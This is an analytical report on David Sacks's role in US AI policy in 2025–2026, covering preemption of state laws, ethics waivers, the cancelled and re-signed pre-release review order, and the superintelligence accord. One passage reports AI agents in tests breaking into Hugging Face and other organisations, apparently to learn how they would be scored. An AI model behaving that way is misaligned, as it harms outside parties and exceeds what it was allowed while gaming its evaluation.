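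Trump signed a version of the order on 11 December 2025. *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, calls it a major victory for Sacks, after officials had shelved the idea the first few times he advocated it. Trump told the Justice Department to challenge in court the state AI laws it considered "onerous" and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had such laws. He also told Sacks and Kratsios to write a proposal for Congress. By then, states had passed more than 100 AI laws, most of which dealt with faked images or required companies to disclose how their systems work.

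The order was Sacks's clearest personal success, because the president adopted it after Congress had rejected the idea twice. But the success was limited, since only Congress or a court can override a state law. Later in December, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York still signed a law on safety at the largest AI developers.

Some of the strongest opposition came from Trump's supporters. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, went to Trump's Florida club to lobby against Sacks's policies. He asked, "Where's the risk mitigation?" and wanted the AI companies to pause their pursuit of superintelligence until people understood the risks better.

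The White House published the proposal for Congress on 20 March 2026. It recommended a single national framework that would override state laws burdening AI development, leave states some powers, such as protecting children, and create no new federal regulator. Six days later, Sacks said he would keep promoting it after leaving his post. He repeated his usual complaint that 50 states were regulating AI in 50 different ways, according to Dir.bg's *Дейвид Сакс напуска поста си на съветник по AI и крипто*, a Bulgarian report on his departure.

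Congress then moved away from his position. By autumn, Cruz was negotiating a bill with the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would let the government block the release of AI models it considered unsafe. After Democrats won Congress in November, Sacks said it was "100%" certain that they would push for AI legislation. He predicted a federal department that would have to approve every frontier model and would lead to "a surveillance and censorship state", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Some Democrats want an agency that could block releases, but the article's account of their plans mentions safety tests and liability, not policing opinions.

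### Long-term risk on the agenda, before and after Sacks

The main federal measure on long-term AI risk was Biden's 2023 executive order until Trump revoked it on his first day in office. Sacks may have advised him to do so, but Trump had promised it during his campaign, and Sacks had not yet begun work.

The Action Plan contains more on catastrophic risk than Sacks's speeches would suggest. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it recommends research on understanding and controlling AI systems. It also recommends stronger safeguards against the misuse of synthetic DNA, and government tests of how useful frontier models are for cyber-attacks and for making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. But it recommends no duties for developers, and it treats these dangers mostly as matters of national security.

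Meanwhile, Sacks was trying to override the only American laws that imposed such duties. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, which includes a model escaping its developer's control, and to report serious incidents. A successful federal ban on such laws would have left long-term risk to the companies, as Sacks wanted, and in September 2026 he still thought safety was up to developers.

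Attention to risk in the White House rose sharply about six weeks after Sacks left, almost certainly because of Anthropic's Mythos model and not his absence. The model's ability to find and exploit security flaws led alarmed officials to consider pre-release review in May 2026, but Trump weakened that plan after a call from Sacks and warnings from industry leaders. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes Sacks as a powerful outside adviser with direct access to the president. He used that access to limit new rules, whereas a czar who shared Ian Hogarth's fears might have used the alarm over Mythos to get permanent ones.

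His opposition to government control over model releases had exceptions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models on national security grounds. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked all users from the models. Sacks defended the government the next day, saying "the ball is in Anthropic's court". He seems to have objected less to the government blocking a model than to a permanent regulator doing so routinely.

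The state of the federal testing centre also suggests that risk was a low priority after Sacks left. Trump's appointees fired one director within days of hiring him in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The White House pointed out that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from PCAST, which Sacks co-chairs.

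Long-term AI risk was low on Sacks's agenda because he thought people were exaggerating it. He worked on AI policy throughout his time in office and knew the arguments about loss of control well enough to argue against them on his podcast. Giving him fewer other duties, such as cryptocurrency, would probably not have changed his priorities. His time in office therefore does not support the idea that everyday politics crowds out attention to long-term risk.

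### Waivers and remaining investments

Sacks could work on AI and cryptocurrency while investing in both because the White House counsel, David Warrington, gave him waivers from conflict-of-interest rules. The first, dated 5 March 2025, covered cryptocurrency. The Lever, an investigative news site, called it a blanket waiver and noted that it came a month after Trump fired the director of the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees those rules.

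Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency-related assets by then, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks personally. He kept some hard-to-sell stakes in private companies connected to digital assets. Warrington wrote that these made up less than 3.8% of Sacks's investments, too little to be likely to affect his integrity, which is the general test in the conflict-of-interest law. But 3.8% of a very large fortune can still be a great deal of money, and the public could not check the figure because Sacks's disclosure was confidential.

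On 6 March, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, wrote to Sacks asking him to explain his conflicts of interest (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Two months later she complained to the ethics office that he had not replied, and asked whether it had supported the waiver. The committee's website carries both letters. Warrington had written that he consulted the office, as the law required, but that the decision belonged to the White House.

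In June, the White House posted a memo on his AI holdings. Axios (2025) reported that he was selling his stakes in companies that build large models or run huge data centres, including xAI and Meta. He also sold his Amazon shares. But he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI.

The New York Times published a long article about those investments at the end of November 2025. Gizmodo's *438 Reasons to Doubt That David Sacks Should Work* highlighted the article's finding that 438 of the companies were software or hardware businesses that present themselves as AI companies but aren't necessarily. A business that uses AI to sell accounting software may gain little from changes in AI policy, and the chance that a given decision by Sacks raised the value of any one of these companies is small. But lighter regulation and heavier federal spending would help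 hundreds of them a little, and conflict-of-interest law handles that kind of broad benefit badly, as it did with Schmidt's commission.

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that Sacks's waivers were "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance. In her view, they lacked the objective analysis needed to show that his work served the public. Warren and Clark criticised the form of the waivers but did not show that Sacks had changed a policy to help a company he owned.

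Sacks's lawyers called the Times article a "hit piece" and said it misunderstood his status as a special government employee, according to TheWrap. The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* reported that they had also urged the paper to abandon the story. Sacks said the paper's reporters had moved to a new accusation each time he disproved one. The Times stood by its reporting. On his podcast, Sacks said that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He added that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments.

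Sacks's point about cost has some merit, since he sold his xAI stake before AI companies rose steeply in value. His point about approval is less convincing, at least for the cryptocurrency waiver, because the law required Warrington to consult the ethics office but not to get its consent. In Britain, Hogarth had to accept stricter and more public arrangements than Sacks did.

Bannon had a different worry, that Sacks would press for a taxpayer rescue if AI investment collapsed, as he had after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. Sacks wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". A few weeks later he wrote that a reversal of the AI boom could cause a recession, which is the usual argument for a bailout.

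### Why he left in March 2026

Sacks told Bloomberg Television on 26 March 2026 that he had used up his allotted days and would co-chair PCAST with Kratsios. An administration official confirmed it to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. The change was smaller than most reports suggested, since Trump had said in December 2024 that Sacks would lead PCAST, and Warren had addressed him as its chair in March 2025. In March 2026, the White House named the council's members, mostly technology executives, and Sacks gave up his post as White House adviser on AI.

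The day limit plausibly explains only part of why Sacks left. If officials thought he had reached the limit, they could not easily have claimed that another year in the same job would be temporary. PCAST takes far less time, so he could serve on it however many days he had already worked. But Trump could also have offered him a full-time appointment. Sacks had refused one in 2024 because he wanted to keep Craft, and he probably still wanted to. He had also just finished the proposal for Congress that Trump had ordered in December.

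Others linked his departure to Iran. On the podcast released on 13 March, Sacks had said the United States should "declare victory and get out" of its war there, which Reuters described as a rare such call from a prominent figure in the administration. Trump said Sacks had not raised the subject with him. Newser's *White House AI, Crypto Czar Says His Time Is Up* (2026) quotes remarks Sacks made to Bloomberg, in which he said that his view was close to the president's and that he did not want to get in the way of the foreign policy team. The only evidence for this explanation is the timing. Trump was still taking Sacks's calls two months later, which suggests that the president was not very angry.

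Anger among Republican governors may have made Sacks easier to replace, but there is little sign that it forced him out. The letter from the 17 governors helped defeat the ban in 2025, and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida kept attacking the idea that winter. Sacks was the official most associated with the ban, and his last proposal came out less than a week before he left. But Trump had known about the governors' objections for nine months when he published that proposal, and the White House did not withdraw it after Sacks left. The reports by Reuters and The Daily Signal do not mention the governors.

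PCAST can only make recommendations, so Sacks lost formal influence, but he kept the influence that came from Trump's trust. When Basu asked in September 2026 about the access Sacks and his podcast colleagues had, White House spokesman Kush Desai replied that Trump had always listened to a variety of experts and that his openness to technology leaders had widened the American lead. By then Sacks had also given his blessing to an industry campaign to spend more than $100 million on the midterm elections.

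### Sriram Krishnan's departure

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI and a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, left three months after Sacks. Brady (2026) recalled in *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration* that Trump's announcement of Krishnan's appointment in December 2024 set off a row among the president's supporters because Krishnan favoured more skilled immigration.

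Sriram Krishnan had more to do with pre-release review than Sacks did. In May 2026 he helped broker an agreement under which Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the government early access to their models, with 30 days to assess their abilities and security risks before public release. *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) reported the deal and his plan to leave at the end of June and start an outside institution to influence AI policy. The deal was voluntary, but it shows that a former investor in Sacks's circle could help set up government testing when a new model had alarmed his colleagues.

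According to The Jerusalem Post's *White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave post*, Krishnan gave no reason for leaving and wrote only that he wanted to help with "some of the large challenges facing America". Sacks praised his work on policy and diplomacy. Trump did not announce a new AI czar post until September. For most of the summer of 2026, while AI agents were causing a series of security incidents, neither Sacks nor Krishnan, the two men Trump had hired to work on AI, was on the White House staff.

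## The executive order on AI that was cancelled in May 2026

On 21 May 2026, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI about three hours before the ceremony. The order would have set up a voluntary system for federal agencies to examine the most capable AI models before companies released them. Several news organisations reported that David Sacks, who had left his White House post eight weeks earlier, had persuaded Trump by telephone not to sign. Trump signed an order with nearly the same text twelve days later.

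Both versions are public, so anyone can compare them. What people told Trump is much harder to establish, because nearly everyone who described the calls did so anonymously.

### Mythos and the plan for pre-release review

Pre-release review became urgent for the White House after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic kept it from the public and shared it with a small group of American technology companies and financial institutions so they could repair their systems first. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the government's response. People familiar with the matter told Mint that Bessent feared AI-led cyber-attacks could severely disrupt the banking system.

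The alarm led the administration to soften its dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year it had designated the company a supply-chain risk because Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May, White House staff were writing guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's new models. The White House also stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies. Kahn noted that officials had not looked as closely at OpenAI's plans to widen access to GPT-5.5, although tests by OpenAI and the British AI Security Institute found it almost as capable as Mythos.

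At the end of April, officials told executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about some of the plans they were considering, including a formal government review of new models, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said companies should release such models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The FDA must approve new medicines before anyone can sell them. Hassett called Mythos the first model of its kind and said his colleagues were working on a system "almost full time", according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked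 him on social media, writing that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

Mythos was probably the main cause of this attention, but not the only one. *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing a source, that a framework for testing AI was being developed before Mythos came out. Under that framework, the Pentagon would lead tests of AI that federal, state and local governments would use. The Commerce Department also had a voluntary programme for testing companies' models before release, which it expanded on 5 May. In Kingdon's terms, the proposals were ready, and Mythos made officials see a problem that the proposals could solve.

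Officials worried that hackers or foreign governments might use an AI model against banks, hospitals and utilities, but their plans did not deal with a model escaping human control.

### What the May draft contained

White House staff wrote the order over several weeks, with considerable advice from technology companies. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked draft in full. Much of the draft was about the government's own computers. It would have given agencies 30 days to start strengthening their defences and required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the industry for finding and patching software flaws.

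Section 3, on pre-release review, caused the trouble. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a new model counted as a "covered frontier model", based on the model's cyber abilities. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. Another clause ruled out any mandatory licence, clearance or permit for AI models.

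The draft order gave the government no power to delay a model's release and did not specify what would happen if testers judged a model dangerous. Mitchell (2026) reported the second omission in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* the day before the planned signing. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, described the draft as about as modest an intervention in frontier AI as the federal government could put on paper.

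Agencies had fought over who would run the reviews. The Commerce Department wanted to keep leading them through its testing centre, and the intelligence agencies wanted to take over. The draft gave the final decision on which models were covered to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking. The Treasury's prominence puzzled people in the industry, since other agencies normally handle software flaws. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggested that it reflected Bessent's outsized role in AI policy after Mythos.

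Some of Trump's own supporters thought the draft was too weak. That week, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives signed an open letter urging him to have the government test and approve powerful models before release. The day after the cancellation, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government safety testing before release.

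### From the briefings to the cancellation

Early in the week of 18 May, three of the officials involved in the draft briefed Sacks: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary; and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the Washington Post's account, syndicated as *Silicon override* (2026), Sacks told them he could accept the order but pushed for a shorter review. On Tuesday the White House shared a summary with the industry.

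On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the Oval Office for a signing the next afternoon. Officials were still arguing late that night about how burdensome the order would be, and Sacks began to object.

He called Trump on Thursday morning. Some executives were already on their way to Washington when the White House e-mailed guests that it was postponing the event. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he said.

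### Competing accounts of the phone calls

*Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026), published in Politico, attributed the cancellation mainly to Sacks. It relied on a senior White House official and two other people. The official said Sacks had called the president without telling anyone, including his own staff, and "derailed it". One of the others said Sacks was not the only obstacle, because some industry leaders also opposed the order.

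The Washington Post also named Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Its three sources said that they and other technology leaders had warned Trump that the reviews could hold back the industry. But one source said the calls with Musk and Zuckerberg took place on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had announced the postponement. If so, the calls could have reinforced his decision but not caused it. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) instead reported that all three men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning.

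Musk called the Post's report false. "I still don't know what was in that executive order," he wrote, adding that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said that Zuckerberg's conversation also came after that decision, according to *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an AFP report carried by Gulf News. Both men had reason to play down their part in an unpopular intervention, but the denials match the timing the Post's own source gave.

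Musk could also have had influence without calling Trump. Semafor reported that he and others had appealed to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. If that is true, his claim that he didn't know what was in the order is hard to believe, but Semafor's sources were also anonymous.

Sacks's part is better supported. According to Mint, Wiles told others that Sacks had persuaded Trump in a last-minute call to cancel the order. Mint also reported that the cancellation surprised and displeased both Wiles and Bessent. As chief of staff, Wiles was in a good position to know, but her remark reached the press second-hand, and officials whose draft had just failed might have preferred blaming an outsider to admitting that the president disliked their work.

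Trump may not have needed much persuading. One of Axios's sources said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". "Doomers" is a dismissive term for people who fear catastrophe from AI. Axios did not name the source, but *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributed the second remark to Sacks, an example of how these stories change as outlets repeat them.

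Four people told Politico that the delay was partly because several chief executives could not attend the signing ceremony at such short notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were planning to send more junior people. This might explain why Trump postponed the ceremony, but not why the review period was shorter when he finally signed.

### Sacks's case against a voluntary system

Sacks told Trump that AI companies were already cooperating with the government and that reviews would slow them down in the race with China. His main objection was that a voluntary system would not stay voluntary, because companies would end up seeking the government's approval for each release and a later administration could make the reviews compulsory. He pointed to President Biden's AI rules as a warning.

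White House officials replied that the order would not bind future administrations. That is true, but a later president would still inherit classified tests, an agreed threshold and companies used to handing over their models, and making that system compulsory would be easier than creating a compulsory one from scratch. However, Biden imposed reporting duties on developers in 2023 without any such system, so cancelling the order would not have protected companies from a president who wanted strict rules.

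A senior official defending the order told Politico that the review was not mandatory, but that the White House had gotten all the companies to agree to abide by it, according to The Daily Beast. This unintentionally strengthened Sacks's argument, because a company that had made that promise could not easily skip a review.

Sacks also said the reviews would delay small updates to existing models. The drafters answered that 90 days was a maximum and that minor updates would not have to wait. But the draft had no clause on updates, so companies would have had to rely on how officials chose to apply it. Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that a 90-day review was a real burden and questioned whether the Commerce Department's testing centre could keep up. They cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who had noted that companies once released six models within three months.

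They still thought the order was worthwhile despite its drawbacks, because the government was already intervening without one. They quoted Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House, calling the existing arrangement "opaque and essentially lawless". Officials had blocked wider access to Mythos without a published rule. Sacks feared that officials would come to control releases, but to some extent they already did, and published rules might have limited their discretion.

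Supporters of the order also cited China, and some officials said that without reviews it could manipulate new American models to launch attacks on the United States. Sacks also saw China as a rival, but he was concerned with how fast American companies could release models.

### Where the companies disagreed

Sacks spoke for only part of the industry. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary reviews. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, had told reporters the week before that the company wanted to innovate "in concert with the government". According to Politico, other industry officials had pushed to cut the review period from 90 days to 14 and to have the intelligence agencies lead the work. Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI had already accepted 30-day tests in the deal that Krishnan helped broker.

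An industry source speaking to Axios asked whether a company that had given its model to the American government for 90 days could still share it with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests, as Britain does.

The May draft is a poor example of what Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking, which was rules that would hurt newcomers. It applied only to models with unusual cyber abilities, which in practice meant the products of a few leading companies, so Anthropic and OpenAI would have borne much of the delay. They may have preferred a known procedure to improvised restrictions like those Anthropic had already faced with Mythos. Meanwhile, OpenAI was pushing for AI rules in the states, and people with knowledge of the matter told Semafor that the White House had approved this despite its earlier order against state AI laws.

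### The order Trump signed in June

After the cancellation, a senior official insisted that the order was only postponed. White House staff discussed a new version with Sacks and Trump on 1 June, and Trump signed it the next day, this time in private. The Federal Register published the official text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the same title as the draft.

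| Subject | May draft | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Length of review | Up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Models covered | Those whose advanced cyber abilities pass a classified threshold | The same |
| Who decides whether a model is covered | Director of the NSA, after consulting others | The same |
| Agencies in charge of the reviews | Treasury, Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cyber agency) | The same |
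| Commerce Department's part | The head of its standards institute, NIST, must be consulted | The commerce secretary must be consulted, through the head of NIST |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, consulting the other security agencies | The same |
| Mandatory licensing | Ruled out | Ruled out, in the same words |

The two texts otherwise differ only in small points of wording. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, lists the shorter review and the added mention of the commerce secretary as the notable changes. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and formerly Vice President Vance's counsel, thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle over the delay but "lost the war". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) also concluded that the core of the draft had survived.

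Sacks's allies gave him more credit. A source told Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) that he had secured the 30-day period, a voluntary system and coverage limited to advanced models. According to the same report, he and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council had pushed for the clause against licensing. Apart from the 30-day period, all of these provisions were already in the May draft. Sacks may have won them earlier, or the source may have overstated his role.

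Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases, according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) from NewsBusters, a conservative site that sided with him. The formal difference was smaller. Both texts set a maximum and no minimum, so a company could have offered 30 days under the May draft too. But officials would probably have treated 90 days as the norm, and the new maximum matched what Google, Microsoft and xAI had already accepted.

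He also wrote that everyone in the discussions had agreed to apply the order only to a large jump in cyber ability, such as Mythos, and not to a new version number. The signed text has no such limit. As Latham & Watkins pointed out, it leaves "covered frontier model" undefined, and it gave officials until 1 August to work out the details. The concession therefore depended on how the NSA's director set and applied the threshold.

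In both texts, the 30-day period comes before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners. Press reports, including Fortune (2026), often described it as a review before public release. A company may give those partners a model like Mythos long before releasing it to the public, so the government could see the model earlier than the reports implied.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as a partnership with industry and repeated Wiles's line about winners and losers. Senator Bernie Sanders said that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained of nearly the opposite, that the "fiction of 'voluntarism'" would help officials extend their control over AI. The order created no legal duties for companies,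 so Sanders was right on that point. Thierer worried about how officials would use the system, a concern much like the one Sacks had taken to Trump in May.

### Sacks's influence after leaving office

In May 2026, Trump still trusted Sacks, and Sacks's former colleagues still briefed him on drafts. Sacks also still co-chaired PCAST, but that role does not explain his influence, since his Thursday call was not committee business and left no public minutes. NewsBusters was still calling him a White House AI adviser in June.

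Sacks had more power to delay the order than to rewrite it. He, or the companies that wanted the same thing, got the review period shortened by 60 days. Bessent, Wiles and the officials who had written the draft were still in their posts the following week and still worried about Mythos. The Treasury kept every role the May draft had given it, despite the industry's doubts. This fits the pattern of Sacks's time in office, when he could often get the president's support but could not make Congress or the states follow.

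The first order might not have gone ahead even without Sacks's call. Trump's stated reason closely matches Sacks's argument about China, but Trump had been making that argument since at least his 2025 AI plan. Axios reported that Trump was not keen on the order either. But he had let his staff negotiate it for weeks and invite guests to the signing, which suggests that someone raised an objection he had not taken seriously before. Sacks is the most likely person, though the evidence comes from unnamed officials, some of whom were angry with him. The evidence about Musk, who had left government a year earlier, is too contradictory to show that he influenced the decision.

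## The White House accord and an AI coordinator from outside the industry, late 2026

When David Sacks left the White House staff in March 2026, his only remaining title was co-chair of PCAST, the president's science and technology council. Trump had set up the council by executive order in January 2025 but went 14 months without appointing any members. On 25 March 2026 he named the first 13 of a possible 24, according to dpa-AFX's *David Sacks And Michael Kratsios Named Co-chairs Of PCAST* (2026). They included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, and Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI and xAI. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, also joined, as did Safra Catz of Oracle, who had served on Schmidt's commission.

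All 13 advisors have a financial stake in AI, according to R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* (2026), and five of them were worth a combined $874 billion at the end of March. Some stakes are indirect. Jacob DeWitte's nuclear company has a deal to power Meta's data centres, and Bob Mumgaard runs a fusion company that would gain from data centres' demand for electricity. The claim is weakest for John Martinis, a Nobel-winning physicist and the only academic in the group, who co-founded a quantum computing start-up.

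Trump's order requires council members with "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation", according to the American Educational Research Association's notice *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026). The council's 12 business people and one academic hardly fit that description, and none of the 13 is known for work on AI safety.

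In March the White House said PCAST would focus on what new technologies mean for American workers, so severe AI risk was not part of its announced task. It also produced little. Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, complained in a letter that the council's latest documents dated from 2021 and that the administration had left the council out of its review of science and technology in 2025. The White House science office's list of announcements from late May to early October 2026 includes no PCAST report. The council seems to have published nothing on AI under Trump's second administration before October, when another body asked it for a study of AI's dangers.

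### How severe AI risk reached the White House in September

AI policy was already on the agenda that summer. Officials finished a framework for voluntary reviews of new models by 1 August, as Trump's June order required, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The framework was a response to the alarm over Mythos and did not deal with models that attack computer systems without being told to. The White House would not say whether it planned to publish it.

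In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves. During the test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test would score them. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. In September it disclosed a fourth incident.

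In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill all humans. According to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, he left before his shares vested, so speaking out probably cost him money.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote about loss of control and asked for outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among developers on how fast to go, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both backed him, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Musk had not signed the statement against superintelligence a year earlier, so this was a partial return to his 2023 position. An executive who asks for a slower pace may only want rivals to slow down,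 but this objection is weaker when several rivals ask together.

Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for them. Two days after the essay, CBS News published an interview in which Sacks spoke of a panic. The headline described him as a top Trump adviser on AI, though he had left the White House staff almost six months earlier.

The following weekend, Trump nevertheless promised to appoint a new AI czar. He also wanted an AI force modelled on the Space Force, the military branch he set up in his first term. Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems*, read this as an attempt to repair the industry's image after weeks of bad publicity and doubted that a new adviser would change the story. This is an opinion piece, but it fits Trump's own statements, in which he did not concede that there was a problem to solve.

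### How the accord came about

Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The idea came from Mark Zuckerberg, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told Gold that Zuckerberg started thinking about it during a state dinner the week before.

This account depends on an unnamed source and makes Zuckerberg look good, but the speed of events makes it plausible. White House staff had spent several weeks on the May draft while agencies fought over who would run the reviews. The accord took about a week because it was one page long and gave no agency anything to do. Zuckerberg was a member of PCAST, but the public notice and minutes rules for PCAST meetings did not apply to whatever he discussed at the state dinner.

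According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, Trump invited technology leaders to a White House lunch on the 29th to discuss AI safety, the industry's growth and data centres, and the signing followed at the end. Six of them signed: Zuckerberg, Amodei, Musk for xAI, Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names others who came to lunch but did not sign: Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and two executives of the software company Palantir. Microsoft's absence from the signatories is the most surprising, since it had agreed in May to let the government test its models.

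The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows, and gave officials 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition. The new term also covers ordinary software, including the chatbot for government services that Trump ordered in a separate document that afternoon. The order will therefore cause a sudden rise in mentions of superintelligence in official papers in late 2026 that does not reflect attention to long-term AI risk.

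### What the six companies promised

The companies agreed to put four kinds of checks on their models. On 3 December they met administration officials and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026), a Singaporean broadcaster.

| Check | What the companies promised in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cyber security, biology and chemistry, and stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
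| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the safeguards work as intended | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the team and the auditor | "Aim" to meet and review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, which governments could later write into law. For now, each company hires its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common auditor appointed by the government or specify a single way of testing.

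Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that deceive consumers, so a signatory that publicly and falsely claimed to have an auditor might face a case. But most of the promises are too general for anyone to prove that a company broke them.

*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the accord as a move in the opposite direction from Trump's June order, contrasting government scrutiny of new models with corporate "self-policing". The contrast is fair as to who does the checking, although the June reviews were also voluntary. The accord goes further than the June order in one respect, because it also covers models that act in ways their developers did not intend, which is closer to loss of control.

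The accord contains only one of the three things Amodei asked for, and in a weaker form. He wanted evaluators to work inside the companies, but an outside auditor may visit only occasionally. The accord has no provision on how fast companies may build more capable models, which was the main subject of his essay.

The December deadlines are tight and slightly out of order. A board committee meeting in January to review compliance will judge controls against minimum standards due by the same date, with help from an auditor hired perhaps a month earlier. The first reviews will probably show whether each company has the right committees and documents, but not whether its controls would have stopped an incident like the one at Hugging Face. At the White House meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries affecting cryptography, the mathematics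 that keeps data secret, posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on 4 October. He told it to coordinate the government's work so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and to deal with consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies on the government's behalf. It reports to him and to Susie Wiles, his chief of staff.

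The Super Intelligence Force is a temporary committee of officials, unlike the Space Force, which Congress created by law and which has its own budget and troops. It formally adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, which started the 120-day deadline for its report to Trump, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The report is therefore due on 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement would give 1 February, but the White House's account of the meeting supports the later date.

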